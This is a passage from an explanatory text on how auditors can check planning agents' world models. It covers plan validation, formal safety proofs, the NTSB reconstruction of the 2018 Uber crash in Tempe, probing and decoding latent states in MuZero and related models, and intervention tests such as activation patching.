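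An auditor can also use a *plan validator*, a program that checks whether a plan would succeed if the world model were right. Given the model's rules, a starting state and a plan, it steps through the actions one at a time, checking that each is allowed in the state where it occurs and that the last state meets the goal. Because it doesn't observe the outside world, it can't detect errors in the rules. If the rules for the warehouse leave out forklifts, a plan to drive straight across the loading bay will pass.

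A system that learns its own rules faces this limit at every step. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and must work out the rules while using as few actions as possible. It can write its current understanding of a game as a Python program, which serves as its world model. Separate functions set up the starting state, apply an action, draw the resulting grid, and classify the state as ongoing, level complete or game over.

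Tycho tests this program by replaying the actions taken so far and comparing the predicted grids with the recorded ones. It can then search the program for a sequence of actions that ends in "level complete". Before the agent uses such a route, the planner replays it in the program and saves a hash of the predicted grid after each action. Lehmann and colleagues state that this establishes the route's "internal consistency under the learned program", but not that it is correct for transitions the agent has never observed. During play, Tycho offers the next action only while the real grid matches the saved hash, so a wrong prediction stops the plan only after the agent has taken the action that exposed it.

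In one of their examples, a game shows the player's remaining moves as a bar of 64 cells, without giving the number. After one move the bar shrinks to 63 cells, which is consistent with any starting budget from 43 to 127 moves. A second move narrows the range to between 43 and 51. Before that second move, a program with a budget of 100 fits every observation, and a 60-move route would pass validation in it, even though the player would run out of moves in the real game.

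Tycho's programs were especially poor at predicting failure. In the three versions of the system that built models with Claude Opus 4.8, the programs could make a prediction for 22 of the logged actions that ended in "game over", and they predicted that outcome for none of them. This is partly expected, since an agent tends to avoid the failures that its model predicts, but validation inside the model can't catch the failures that the model doesn't predict.

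Matching the record more closely also didn't guarantee better play. When Tycho repaired its program automatically after every mismatch, 88.1% of the predictions that Lehmann and colleagues graded were correct, against 16.2% when the agent decided when to ask for repairs. The automatic version scored lower for efficiency, 83.07 against 88.49 out of 100. Each score comes from a single run over 25 games, so the difference could be chance. Lehmann and colleagues treat agreement with past observations as "evidence rather than proof". This limit doesn't have to prevent good play, since Tycho later completed all 183 levels with two newer language models. But in a game the agent can check each step and restart a level after a failure, which a robot often can't do.

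### Guarantees relative to a world model

A formal proof can cover more than a single plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the warehouse robot, such a proof might show that the chance of hitting a person is below one in a million per trip, provided that people and forklifts move as the model describes.

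One objection is that nobody has a model of people and forklifts that deserves this much trust. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes proving that an output meets a stated specification from proving that it is correct about the world. Koomullil, who works for Ascendr, attempts only the first, because the second would require a formal description of the world.

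In Koomullil's experiment, a checker used formal proofs to decide whether an agent's actions in a test file system met written safety conditions. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil planted, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns, but the target was 95%. The proofs were sound, but the other unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them.

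The objection has two good replies. First, the model can allow for every movement that a forklift can make at up to 3 metres per second, instead of predicting where the driver will go. A proof then holds whatever the driver does, as long as the forklift stays within that speed. This makes the robot very cautious, because two seconds from now the forklift could be anywhere within 6 metres. Second, the robot can check its assumptions as it runs and stop if one fails, much as Tycho drops a route when the grid doesn't match.

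Koomullil adds that the assumptions behind a proof are at least stated, so people can inspect and reject them. This is an advantage over a bare score of −115. How much it helps depends on whether people can write down the assumptions that matter, which seems feasible for a fenced-off warehouse with a few known machines but much harder for a public road.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the vehicle from a Volvo XC90. Its software labelled each object it detected, predicted the object's path and planned the vehicle's movements around that path. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated the crash and published a timeline from the vehicle's logs:

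| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's way |
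| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The investigators used these entries to explain the failure. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without predicting that she would walk across the road.

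The log also shows why the software responded late. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it was worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

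According to the NTSB, the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A rerun could have reproduced every label and path in the table, and an auditor who checked nothing else would have reported no fault. The errors were in the rules for predicting paths and responding to emergencies.

The investigators depended heavily on Uber for this evidence. According to the NTSB, the company supplied a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of the sensor information, which the investigators used to build the timeline. In the RAILS ranking, the labels and predicted paths would probably count as self-report.

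Volvo's factory-fitted modules separately recorded the vehicle's movements around the time of the impact, and the NTSB found these data consistent with Uber's. The published comparison covers only the vehicle's movements, so it provides no second source for the labels or predicted paths. Some of the published figures also agree with each other. The vehicle was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, which implies an average speed of 42.5 miles per hour and fits the recorded fall in speed from 44.8 to 39 miles per hour.

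Other records settled a dispute about what the operator was doing just before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the vehicle's tablet, but the tablet's data contained no sign of this, and records from her phone and a streaming service indicated that she had been streaming a video.

The investigators couldn't tell whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took over, because there was a slight communication delay. The plan's presence in the log didn't establish that the vehicle had carried it out. The published timeline also has no scores for any manoeuvres the software considered and rejected, so a reader can't tell how close the software came to braking earlier.

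The logs also could not show whether different software would have saved the woman's life. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving tests. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

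Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software, from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The rerun is better evidence of the software's first reaction than of what would have followed, because a braking vehicle would soon have been in a different position and its sensors would have recorded different data. Uber had also changed the software partly in response to what investigators found, so success on this case is weak evidence about how the software would handle another.

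The timeline also doesn't show why the software kept changing the label. It records the switches from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", but not what in the sensor data caused each one.

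## Reading the simulated states

Uber's log contained readable labels, such as "other" and "bicycle". The warehouse robot's log would instead contain a latent state for each simulated second, perhaps several hundred numbers whose meanings nobody chose. The numbers may not represent forklifts at all, because a planner can compute good scores without representing them.

### Models that only have to get the value right

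Because MuZero learns only from rewards, values and move choices, its latent states can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, a basic step in planning. For a given state, a policy, and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

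expected reward of the next step + γ × expected v of the next state

where the policy picks the action, the model supplies the reward and the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update in every state for every policy and function in those sets. The predicted states themselves don't have to agree.

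For example, suppose the robot is about to drive into an aisle. A clear aisle is worth −8. A blocked aisle is worth −20, whether a pallet or a packer is in the way, because the robot has to turn back in both cases. The step costs 1 point, and we leave out discounting. Here are the real chances and two models that get them wrong:

| | Clear | Pallet | Packer | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 60% | 30% | 10% | −13.8 |
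| Model without packers | 60% | 40% | 0% | −13.8 |
| Model without pallets | 60% | 0% | 40% | −13.8 |

The three updates are identical, so a planner would make the same choice with any of them. A learned model could also merge the pallet and the packer into one latent state that means "blocked". No probe could then tell which of the two the model had predicted, because the latent state would be the same for both. A model could even predict with certainty that the robot ends up elsewhere in the warehouse, at a spot worth −12.8, and its update would also be −13.8.

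Requiring the model to match more functions rules out some of these alternatives. With a second function that gives −100 for a packer and 0 for everything else, the updates become −11, −1 and −41, so neither wrong model passes. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model can remain. This may take many functions. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 360 free numbers. Their bound implies that matching five independent functions under every action can still leave up to 200 of them undetermined.

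Engineers have a good reason to accept this. In tests on small problems, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) says a benefit of the principle is that models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. But the reward determines what counts as unrelated, so if the reward doesn't distinguish packers from pallets, the model doesn't have to either.

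Grimm and colleagues describe MuZero as a loose example of value equivalence. They also suggest that it trains on enough policies and functions to cover much of what planning requires. If so, its latent states should contain more than just a value.

### Pictures from MuZero's latent states

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero on MountainCar, a control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's position and velocity describe the situation completely. In one version, MuZero's latent state had four numbers, which the researchers reduced to three for plotting using *principal component analysis*, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

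The plot showed a bent and stretched but recognisable copy of the real grid of positions and speeds, although nobody had trained MuZero to reproduce the grid. States with similar values lay close together.

These latent states came from real observations. To study simulated ones, de Vries and colleagues plotted two paths from the same starting state and list of actions. For one path, they encoded each observation along the way. For the other, they encoded only the first observation and used MuZero's dynamics function to predict the later latent states. The two paths should have coincided, but in their experiments the simulated one repeatedly ran through a completely different region of the latent space. MuZero's training does not penalize this gap.

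The simulated states were still useful. The agent kept solving the problem when it received a real observation only every tenth step, although this result comes from a single repetition. A simulated state can therefore be good enough for planning even if it lies in a region where a decoder trained on real observations had no training data.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder together with MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. MuZero played the board games slightly better with the decoder, and the effect on the Atari games varied. Joint training also pushes the latent states to keep visual detail that an ordinary MuZero might drop, so the decoded pictures may make an ordinary MuZero look more readable than it is.

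Guei and colleagues first decoded latent states of the current game position. The stones were in the right places and most Atari objects had the right outlines, but the ball in Breakout was missing. They then decoded states that the dynamics function predicted up to 20 steps ahead. The Go and Gomoku boards stayed accurate for the first few steps but were blurred by step 20. The Atari images became inaccurate sooner, mostly in small or moving elements such as the paddle, the ghosts and the score. Training used rollouts of only five steps, and the Atari images became much worse beyond that length.

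They also decoded the states in a Gomoku search tree. States that followed illegal moves, or moves made after the game had ended, produced blurred boards. An auditor who relied on these pictures would have dismissed the states past the end of the game as nonsense, even though MuZero's predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past that point.

Guei and colleagues conclude that MuZero plays well because planning corrects the errors of its dynamics function, but "corrects" is too strong as a general claim. In Go and Gomoku, averages of many predicted values were more accurate than single predictions because some predictions were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made little difference. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse when the search ran to thousands of simulations. Averaging can't remove an error that most of the predictions share. Even where it makes the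 score more accurate, every state in the tree remains as inaccurate as before.

### What a decoder adds and leaves out

Suppose an auditor trains a decoder on the robot's camera images and their latent states, then applies it to the sixth simulated second in the loading bay. The decoder produces a clear picture of a forklift, but the auditor still needs to know whether the world model predicted one.

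A decoded picture can show details that the latent state doesn't contain. If the latent state means only "blocked", and forklifts caused nine out of ten blockages in the training images, a decoder built to produce realistic pictures will usually show a forklift. A decoder trained to minimise the error of each pixel will produce an average of everything that could be there, mostly forklift with a trace of pallet. The blurred picture looks worse but is more useful to an auditor, because the blur is a sign that the latent state doesn't specify what the obstacle is.

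Decoders also leave things out. Guei and colleagues used images of 96 by 96 pixels, and a ball that covers four of those 9,216 pixels contributes very little to the decoder's training error. The ball's absence from the decoded Breakout images therefore doesn't show that MuZero's simulated states no longer represented it.

An auditor can stage two scenes to test whether the decoder adds detail that the latent states don't contain. The auditor parks a forklift in the bay, has the robot simulate its approach, and saves the latent states, then replaces the forklift with a pallet and repeats the process. If the two sets of states differ no more than states from repeated simulations of one scene, any forklift in the decoded picture came from the decoder.

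Another test is to train a second decoder on images in which pallets outnumber forklifts. If the two decoders show different objects for the same latent state, the state doesn't specify the object. The auditor can also re-encode the decoded picture and compute its value. A large change suggests that the picture lacks something that affected the score. For actions the robot took, the simplest test is to compare the decoded prediction with the camera image from that moment.

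Some simulated states seem to be readable. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) describes a navigation model that predicts a latent state 0.4 seconds ahead. Decoders recovered free space, depth and object layout more accurately from that state than from the features that four standard image encoders computed from the real future image. However, most of a scene doesn't change in 0.4 seconds, so much of what the decoders recovered may have come from what the model had already observed.

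### Probing for one thing at a time

Probes, which read out one property instead of a whole scene, are the natural tool for models without a decoder. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) discusses one such model, V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of internet video. V-JEPA 2 is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a type of model that predicts latent states instead of pixels and deliberately has no decoder to turn those states into images.

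Researchers usually grade a probe by R². A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means that it does worse. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on Atari games. IRIS divides each image into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones, while DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise. The correct answers came from the game's memory. With linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the latent numbers, the best results for Breakout were:

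| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

As the first row shows, a probe can read the paddle's position straight from the pixels, so the near-perfect paddle scores don't show what the models learned. The ball's position is much better evidence because the same kind of probe can't read it from raw pixels. Zhang also found that a probe on the output of IRIS's image encoder scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and that the predicting part of the network raised this only to 0.85. This probe therefore mostly measured perception rather than prediction.

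When IRIS's internal state was shifted along the direction a probe had found, its predictions changed, and larger shifts changed them more. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses the information. Large shifts in random directions might change the predictions too, so an auditor should compare the two before accepting that conclusion.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that a world model can make wrong predictions even when probes read its states perfectly. They tested a planner on CartPole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The planner's world model was a CartPole simulator with random errors added to its predictions. The states consisted of the true positions and speeds, so the probes kept an R² of 1 however large the errors became, but the planner's performance still fell. Similarly, a probe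 can establish that a latent state contains a forklift's position, but the world model may still predict that the forklift will move the wrong way.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore propose a second measurement, *latent rollout consistency*. It is the R² between the latent state the model predicts after a given number of actions and the latent state its encoder computes from what actually happened after those actions. It requires no decoder or labels, but it needs a companion test of what the latent states contain, because a model that encodes every situation almost identically would have latent states that are easy to predict but useless.

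The researchers applied both tests to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM (a JEPA for control) on CartPole and two other simple problems. Probes recovered positions well, with errors 0 to 7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled answers. For speeds, the errors were 3 to 22% as large, and models that worked from images did much worse than models that received the true state. One image can't show how fast something is moving, so a model that works from images has to infer speed from several. On CartPole, TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps was 97.4% with the true state as input and 29.6% with images. Adding the true speeds to the images raised it to 80.8%.

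High reward did not require accurate rollouts. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks from images despite very low consistency, possibly because their learned policies and value functions made up for bad predictions. LeWM's consistency on CartPole was 96.7% after ten steps, but it scored only 151 points, against 757 with the true state, because swinging up the pole takes far more than ten steps. These results weaken the claim in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) that helping an agent act is a stronger test of a world model than probing it.

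The test sequences used random actions, chosen to cover many states. A trained agent acts quite differently, so its rollouts may be better for the plans it normally considers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their findings as counterexamples and don't claim that every latent world model fails this way.

The choice of layer matters in large networks. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2's middle layers did better than its final ones on a test of whether the model registers physically impossible events as surprising. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) also found the relevant information easiest to read at middle to late depth. But in *What, Where, and How* (2026), probes for impossible events performed no better than chance on the IntPhys 2 benchmark at any depth of any model tested, including V-JEPA 2, although the study's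 probes read some camera movements very well. The benchmarks and probes differ between these studies, so a failed probe shows only that the probe didn't find the information on that test. The most important layer for an auditor to probe is the one that feeds the planner. If information about a forklift is readable in the middle of the encoder but absent from its output, the planner's score can't depend on it.

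### When latent states provably match reality

A latent state can contain all the information about a scene and still be very hard to read. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled CartPole's true state with reversible steps that lost no information, and after two steps LeWM could no longer solve the task. This leaves open whether training is guaranteed to undo such scrambling.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that there is, under strict conditions. They consider a world with a fixed number of real variables, such as joint angles, which an unknown process turns into images. LeJEPA, a training method for image encoders, has two objectives. The first makes the latent states of related images (here, images from two moments close together in time) as similar as possible. The second makes the latent states as a whole follow a standard Gaussian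 distribution, or bell curve, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same state.

The theorem assumes that the real variables are independent of each other, that each follows a bell curve, and that each changes from z to z′ by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is also Gaussian and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next. An encoder that meets both objectives perfectly must then recover the real variables up to a rotation or reflection.

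The proof depends on how well different functions of z persist over time. With ρ = 0.9, a linear function of z has a correlation of 0.9 between the two moments, a purely quadratic one has 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one has 0.729. If a latent number is 80% linear and 20% quadratic (measured by variance), its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Any nonlinearity in how the latent state encodes the real variables therefore makes the latent states of neighbouring images less similar than they could be, and perfect training removes that nonlinearity.

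Because of the remaining rotation, a single latent number may not correspond to a single real variable. In a rotated version of two joint angles, for example, the first number might be 0.8 times one angle plus 0.6 times the other. A linear probe can undo the rotation exactly, but the auditor needs some labelled examples to train it. *DSReg* (2026) presents a method intended to recover each variable separately, leaving only their order and signs undetermined.

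A second theorem shows that the Gaussian assumption is essential. It covers all worlds in which independent variables keep the same distribution over time and change by a predictable part plus independent noise. Among these, only Gaussian variables guarantee a linear match. Many facts that matter in a warehouse don't meet these conditions. Whether a forklift is in the bay is a yes-or-no variable, so it isn't Gaussian, and the positions of the robot and a packer who steps aside for it aren't independent.

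Klindt and colleagues also bound the error that results from imperfect training. If δ is how far the similarity objective falls short of its optimum, and ε is how far the latent numbers are from being uncorrelated with variance 1, then the mean squared error after the best rotation is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12. An operator could estimate δ and ε from the training run, but the bound applies only if the world is Gaussian, which Klindt and colleagues concede nobody can establish from observations alone.

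The size of the latent state also matters. When the latent state had fewer numbers than there were real variables, the encoder kept some directions of variation intact and lost the others, instead of blurring all of them slightly. The researchers don't know what determines which directions it keeps.

Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem covers encoders that recover the real variables up to a rotation. If the cost doesn't change under rotation, planning in the latent space gives the same best plan and the same score as planning with the real variables. Distance to a goal can meet this condition, provided that the goal goes through the same encoder. A penalty on one particular variable, such as the gap between robot and forklift, generally doesn't meet it. The theorem also assumes that the planner correctly predicts what each action does. Klindt and colleagues state that a system must still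 learn to make these predictions, so the guarantee covers how the encoder represents a situation but not whether a rollout is correct.

They tested the theory on images of Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints. R² reached 0.95 when they sampled the joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes, which amounts to exploring evenly in all directions. But it never exceeded 0.5 on recordings of an arm pursuing goals.

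That second figure measures how well the joint angles predict the latent state, while an auditor's probe predicts the angles from the latent state. In the same run that gave 0.5, a linear probe did this with R² of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two angles. But when the paired images were consecutive frames, R² was 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other, which is no better than always guessing the average. An auditor who tested only the first joint would have missed this failure.

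The encoder trained on goal-directed recordings also produced worse plans. For each of 30 random pairs of start and goal, the researchers drew a straight line in latent space and converted it back into arm movements. The evenly trained encoder's paths were statistically indistinguishable from ideal ones, while the other encoder's were longer. The goal-directed recordings broke several assumptions at once, including the bell curve and the equal speed of the two joints, so the experiment doesn't show which broken assumption made the plans worse.

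Klindt and colleagues recommend training data that resemble a random walk in all directions. Such data are easy to collect with a simulated arm, but a warehouse robot mostly follows useful routes, and letting it move at random around packers and forklifts would be dangerous. Its latent states may therefore be hardest to read in situations it has rarely been in, such as a collision in the loading bay.

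### Training for readable states

Operators can also build readability in. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a world model whose training loss includes the errors of linear probes:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × probe error

A larger λ puts more pressure on the network to keep the chosen variables, such as position and speed, where a linear probe can find them. Somebody has to choose these variables in advance and supply their true values during training. *LpWM* (2026) describes a JEPA that requires neither step. Its latent states are sparse, meaning that many of their numbers are zero, and its developers argue that this makes the dynamics easier to learn and interpret.

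For the warehouse robot, an operator could add the forklift's position to the probe loss and give auditors the trained probe. The auditors could then see where the world model placed the forklift at each simulated second. But the reward and value functions might not use that part of the latent state, and might penalise the loading bay for some other reason.

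## Whether the simulation decides the action

Even if a probe detects a forklift in the simulated loading bay and a rerun reproduces the score of −115, the simulated collision explains the robot's choice only if a different simulated outcome would have led to a different choice. An auditor who has the robot's weights and code can test this by changing parts of the computation and rerunning it.

### Altering the score, the prediction or the search

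The simplest change the auditor can make is to replace the loading bay's score of −115 with −15 and let the rest of the software run. The bay's score is now higher than the main aisle's −18, so the robot should take the bay. If it still takes the main aisle, something other than the scores ruled out the bay.

The probe found a forklift in the simulated states, but that doesn't show what produced the score. To test that, the auditor replaces those states with states from a simulation of an empty bay, and the software computes the reward again. Without a collision, the bay should score −15. If it still scores about −115, something other than that forklift produced the score.

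The auditor can also remove the search and let the robot act on its policy alone. If the robot then drives into the bay, the search had been keeping it out. If it still takes the main aisle, the search made no difference that morning, but it may still be able to control the robot, since the policy and the simulation may have agreed. To check, the auditor can restore the search and add a simulated collision to the main aisle, which lowers that route's score to −118. If the robot now goes behind the racks, the search can override the policy.

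Whether an edit changes the action depends on when it is made and how much it covers. MuZero picks moves by visit count, so raising a move's mean value after the search has finished does not change the choice. The auditor has to change the predicted value earlier, while the search can still redistribute its visits. In the cross-entropy method, editing one of the 30 best sequences barely changes the plan. A useful edit would cover every sampled sequence that enters the bay.

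Chance can hide an edit's effect. If an edit raises a move's probability from 30% to 50%, a single rerun may well produce the same action as before, so the auditor should compare probabilities. The auditor also needs a control edit of similar size, such as changing the crate's colour. If that changes the route too, the planner may only be reacting to an unfamiliar latent state.

### MuZero without its search

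DeepMind researchers ran the removal test on MuZero. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained it with search on eight tasks and compared its results with and without search at the moment of decision. Without search, MuZero drew each action at random according to the network's prior. In the last column, 0% is the score of an untrained agent and 100% that of full MuZero:

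| Task | With search | Without search | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go, games won | 72% | 40% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Sokoban, puzzles solved | 97% | 85% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |

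The median was 90.3%, and search made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go. In most of these tasks, an auditor who explained MuZero's play by its simulations would overstate their role.

However, simulation had mattered a great deal during training. MuZero trains its prior to imitate the results of its searches, so past simulations influence which actions the prior favors. A version that trained with only one step of look-ahead, and also acted without search, reached a median of 46.7%. Similarly, simulated collisions during training could have taught the warehouse robot's policy to avoid the loading bay. The policy would still avoid it if the search were removed today, and the auditor would have to examine the training process to find the simulation's influence.

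In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found larger gains from search. They trained 30 agents each for CartPole and Lunar Lander, and 20 for Breakout. In all three tasks, searching led to substantially better results than sampling from the prior at every stage of training. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they share no tasks and Hamrick's results already range from 33% to 100%. They show that an auditor has to test the system under audit rather than rely on a figure from another system.

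Removing the search removes both the predicted states and the value function's estimates for them. To separate the two, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates with random rollouts in the learned model. With enough simulations, search still improved on the prior in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but far less than search with a perfect model did. In Breakout, it no longer beat the prior.

Part of the gain in both studies could come from the temperature used to choose moves rather than from the search itself. In the earlier MuZero example, the visits (6, 3 and 1) were in the same proportions as the priors, but at a temperature of 0.25 the program plays move A about 94% of the time, compared with 60% when it samples from the prior. Removing the search would therefore make the program's play more random, even though the search never changed which move ranked first. An auditor should apply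 the same temperature to both versions or compare their top-ranked moves.

An auditor also can't infer from average performance how often the search changed an action. If the search changes 1% of a robot's decisions, independently of each other, and a trip takes 100 decisions, about 63% of trips include at least one changed decision. A changed decision could be the one the auditor is investigating.

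### How well plans predict behaviour

An auditor who can't alter the software might instead test how well its recorded plans predict what it does next. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this with four agents in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model. DRC has no world model but does better with more computing time, so researchers call it an implicit planner. IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

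For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to forecast the next five moves, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, 40% of forecasts were correct when the network received only the current position and move. This rose to 87% when the network also received the rollout that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans led to a similar improvement. MuZero searches again after every move and can drop an earlier plan, so even a real plan need not predict its later moves perfectly.

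DRC and IMPALA have no rollouts, so Chung and colleagues supplied the agents' internal activations instead, which are the numbers the networks compute when choosing a move. The activations improved the forecasts moderately for both agents. Because they helped for IMPALA too, the improvement for DRC doesn't establish that its activations contain a plan. The activations may just represent the position in a form that is easier to learn from.

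Another experiment shows why prediction is weak evidence of cause. The researchers trained separate world models for DRC and IMPALA, simulated each agent for five steps, and used the results to forecast its moves. These forecasts were more accurate than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans, although DRC and IMPALA had never used a world model to choose a move. An operator could fill a log with such simulations after the fact, and the log would predict the agent's behaviour extremely well without explaining how the agent chose its moves.

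When the world model was poor, forecasts based on genuine plans generally lost less accuracy than forecasts based on simulating the agent. The researchers tested this with a smaller model, a game that ignored a quarter of the player's moves, and a display that showed the player slightly out of place. The result makes sense because a planner follows its plan even when the plan rests on false predictions. However, these tests included only one trained agent of each type.

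Chung and colleagues also forecast whether the player would step on a tile they had painted blue at random. Plans helped with this forecast, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because the tile had no effect on the reward. The researchers had trained the world models of MuZero and Thinker to reproduce the whole picture, including the blue tile, which MuZero's usual training doesn't require.

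### Look-ahead inside a single network

If a network plans without a separate simulator, it has no rollout to edit, so researchers first have to find something inside the network that serves the same function.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with tree search, but they studied only the network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), describes a network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network computes a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter what it has computed about a single square.

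Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network solves but that are hard to judge without considering future moves. For example, the solution might start with a sacrifice, which the opponent captures, followed by a winning third move. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly changed board where the solution no longer works. Then they copied the numbers the network had computed for one square from the second run into the first, a method called *activation patching*. If this lowers the probability the network gives to the correct first move, its choice depended on what it had computed for that square.

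The researchers measured support in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the correct move divided by the probability of all others. A fall from 80% to 50%, for instance, is a drop of 1.39. Changing the network's numbers for the squares where certain future moves would land had an unusually large effect. Changing them for the third move's landing square made the network less likely to play the first move. The researchers also found that some attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares, carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

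A probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. This result alone shows only that the information was present, but the patching shows that the network's choice depended on it. Neither result shows that the network steps through the moves one by one, as MuZero does. The 2025 follow-up reports signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play.

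Look-ahead can also run without deciding the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network favours the correct move in an earlier layer and then drops it. The paper repeats Jenner's analyses on these puzzles and finds that look-ahead still works but learned preferences override it. In such a position, an auditor with a good probe would find the winning line even though the network plays a different move.

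In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on DRC's activations to predict, for each square of a Sokoban puzzle, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. Together, the predictions formed routes across the board. When the researchers kept the player still for a few steps at the start of a puzzle, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network were using the time to plan.

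The researchers then edited the routes in puzzles that had a short way and a long way to the same result. They added the probes' direction vectors to the activations so that the activations represented the long way, and in most cases DRC took it. This is close to replacing the simulated forklift with an empty bay, and it is much stronger evidence of planning than the improved forecasts in Chung's study. Edits to distant squares are more convincing than edits next to the player, which might push it into its next move without any plan.

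### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Patching and probing require access to the network. However, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour alone can be enough to recover a model of the environment, provided the agent can pursue many different goals.

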